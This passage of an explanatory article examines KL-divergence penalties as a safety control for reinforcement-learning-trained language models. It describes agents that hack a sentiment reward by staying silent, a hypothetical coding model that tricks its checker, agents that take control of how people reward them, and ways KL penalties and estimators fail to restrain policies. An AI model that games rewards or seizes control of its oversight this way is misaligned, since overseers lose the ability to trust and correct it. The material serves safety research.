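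The strength of the bound depends on Δ, which includes the lengths of programs that compute U and recognize E, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. Cohen and colleagues call this constant small but don't estimate it. If the whole instruction took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above any budget discussed so far. Δ also includes the bits needed to write down the target reward multiplied by the probability of the agent's entire history. Adjusting the target can make this number simpler, but stating it to within 1% still takes about 7 bits, plus the bits for its order of magnitude.

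The other assumptions are idealized too. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the optimizer needs enough computing power to search through policies. The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget, but it doesn't show that this policy is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues defend that premise separately, for agents that could secure the highest reward only by taking control of how people reward them.

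A cap on the density ratio would limit the damage better. A 1% quantilizer could raise the probability of the 20-bit behavior from one in a million to at most one in 10,000, though this protection also depends on the behavior being rare under the base policy.

### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral base model, which was also the base policy, wrote the student's side. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

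They first tried a constant KL penalty per token, as is usual in RLHF. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that cannot exceed a given KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

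The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many more fit into an episode. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget early to establish mutual silence, which then took little further divergence to maintain. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents could not make silence certain, but they used nearly all their budget to make it more likely.

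GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with the larger KL budget, with 95% margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. Under a budget of 10 nats, a policy can show a habit in every episode only if the base policy shows it in at least one episode in 22,026, and they doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. But if an agent showed the habit in only half of its episodes, 10 nats would be enough even at a base rate of one in two billion. The 10-nat agents were only moderately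 successful at staying silent, so the comparison with real teachers is suggestive at best.

The experiment shows that an optimizer can use a modest KL budget to move a language model into a simple pattern that earns reward but makes the conversation worse. It doesn't test the theorem, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator and silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

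### A base policy that asks for help

They propose keeping the KL budget but using a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. This imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in earlier work, keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in the set. Suppose one model predicts that traders will hold a stock with probability 90% and sell it with probability 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator holds with probability 60%, sells with probability 10%, and asks a person for help in the remaining 30% of cases.

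If the set contains the true model of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. The density ratio P/Q is then at least as large as P/T for every action, so

KL(P‖Q) ≥ KL(P‖T)

Any KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also holds relative to the people it imitates. If those people would never take some action, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it either.

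Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic model. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble could miss an important possibility. The imitator also requires human labor. The set has to be wide enough to include the true model, and a wider set leads to more requests for help. The probability of asking falls to zero over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite. But it could fall only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions, which is still about 1% at the millionth decision. A base policy that rules out everything people would never do may also rule out unfamiliar actions that are better than theirs.

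### From tokens to whole responses

A response's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens, so a small average per token can add up to a large total. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens and 10 nats over 10,000. In the worst case, a bad outcome with a probability of one in a million under the base policy rises to 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats.

The 20-nat budget in the Mixtral experiment is only 0.08 nats per token when spread over the whole transcript. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes but kept the total budget fixed, which lowers the average per token, silent turns stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Once a policy has moved into a simple pattern, the base model assigns high probability to continuing it. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

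Training software often uses the average KL per token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, estimates the log density ratio of each response and divides it by the number of tokens. A developer has to multiply each response's figure by its token count before comparing it with any of the bounds. The training objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also averages over tokens, but it divides the reward term by the same length, so averaging doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty within a response.

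If a harm depends on a sequence of actions, as it can for an agent that acts over months, the relevant divergence is the total over the whole sequence rather than the total for one response.

### Why reinforcement learning often stays close

Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less than it is allowed to. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained on problems with checkable answers. At each position in responses to competition math problems, they measured how much each trained version's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a version trained without any KL term, and at more than 98% for a version trained under stricter constraints. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy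 given answers, changed many more positions.

The trained model's accuracy gain depends heavily on the few changed positions. When the researchers inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses, accuracy rose toward the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's responses removed the gain.

The total KL divergence can be large even when few positions change. If 2% of the positions in a 10,000-token response each add 0.5 nats, the total is 100 nats. The researchers also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 0.69 nats. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to nearly 1 adds about 20.7 nats of KL divergence but at most 0.69 nats of Jensen–Shannon divergence.

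In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for the closeness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments.

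They say this happens because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. It raises the probability of successful outputs the model already produces and does not pull the model toward examples from elsewhere. They prove that, in a simplified setting with a yes-or-no reward, training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(P‖Q) among all available policies that always succeed.

If every policy is available, the closest perfect policy is the base policy restricted to successful outputs, which is a quantilizer with q equal to the base policy's success rate. If the base policy succeeds 30% of the time, the divergence is 1.2 nats and no output becomes more than 3.3 times as likely. If the base policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 6.9 nats and no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely.

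The closest successful policy can still be a bad one, so this tendency is not a guarantee. Suppose a coding model never solves a certain problem honestly, but one time in a million it writes a program that tricks the checker. The closest policy that always passes the checker is one that always cheats, 13.8 nats away. The theorem also doesn't cover learned reward models, which keep rewarding further change after an answer is good enough. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has tested the pattern on frontier models. They measured harm by lower scores on standard benchmarks, which would not reveal a rare disaster. KL(Q‖P) was the divergence that best predicted forgetting, but it does little to stop a policy from adding new behavior.

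### KL terms in current training

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to include a KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes one relative to a reference model, but reports that the best strength varies by subject and that performance on mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the term because the two available GPUs could not hold both a reference model and the model being trained.

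Where a KL term remains, it may not measure divergence from a trusted base policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, then combining them through on-policy distillation, in which the final model trains on its own outputs to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. A small divergence in the last stage shows that the model resembles its teachers, including in any errors they learned during reinforcement learning.

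Other methods update the reference policy during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new training method with a version of GRPO that penalizes divergence from the recent policy used to generate the training data. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one and reports better results than with a fixed reference.

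When the reference policy is updated after each stage of training, small divergences at each stage can produce a large divergence from the base policy. Suppose the proxy reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and training reaches the exact solution with β = 1. Each stage then raises the mean reward by 1, at a divergence of 0.5 nats from the previous reference. After ten stages, the mean has risen by 10 and the divergence from the base policy is 50 nats, ten times the sum of the divergences at each stage.

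Adding a KL penalty doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting its proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a language-model judge, both without a KL penalty and with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar in all five settings.

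### Biased estimates of the divergence

Even a recipe with a fixed reference policy may not penalize the intended quantity. Two estimators are common. K1 is the logarithm of the density ratio for each sampled token, log(P/Q). K3 is

Q/P − 1 − log(Q/P)

which is never negative and usually varies less between samples. Both give the right KL divergence on average, but training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the estimate moves the policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is right. If training subtracts K1 from the reward, the gradient is correct on average. If training differentiates K1 directly as part of the loss, the gradient averages zero and provides no restraint.

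The usual form of GRPO differentiates K3 in the loss. As *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains, this gives the gradient of KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). The difference matters most for behavior that is rare under the base model. Suppose the base model writes a certain token once in a million times, and the policy now writes it 10% of the time. The slope of KL(P‖Q) with respect to that probability is 11.6, while the slope of KL(Q‖P) is 1.1, so the GRPO term penalizes a further increase only about a tenth as strongly. The GRPO term becomes the stronger of the two only when the policy has almost stopped writing what the base model would write.

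In Shah and colleagues' experiments on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, K3 in the loss was stable, but the unbiased method performed better on both the training task and other tasks. All the configurations they analyzed are biased when an older version of the policy generates the training data, as often happens in practice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects K3 for this mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled.

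Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyze another error, which comes from clipping each response's log density ratio to a fixed range. Clipping is meant to keep a few extreme samples from destabilizing training, but the error it adds does not shrink with more data. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one kind of response from one in a million to 10%, with all other relative odds unchanged. The true divergence is 1.06 nats, but clipping log ratios at 5 lowers the measured value to 0.41.

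### Base rates too small to sample

Even an accurate KL figure has to be combined with a base rate, which quickly becomes impractical to measure by direct sampling when the event is rare. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliably measuring a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million samples. A one-in-a-million failure would still happen 2,500 times a day at 2.5 billion messages a day, the volume they cite for ChatGPT.

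Small samples can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful response.

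Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, which applies a change of measure to estimation. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method works poorly if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harm that the original does. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which provide little evidence about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

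Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their program pauses many partly written responses at intervals, copies those that seem likely to produce the event, and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining responses so that the estimate is right on average. A poor guess about which responses are promising makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers a simpler problem with still smaller probabilities. The event is that a particular token is the model's top choice for a random input, which happens at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A market crash is much harder to define, and a program that estimates its probability needs some way to recognize one.

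The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without finding an example of one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were independently active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The center's experiments had not yet done better than importance sampling. The center also doesn't know how to build a detector that catches nearly all catastrophes and still lets useful systems operate.

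A base rate also depends on the situation. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The events in Cohen and colleagues' theorem have never happened, so developers can't sample the base policy's behavior after them without first imagining and simulating them.
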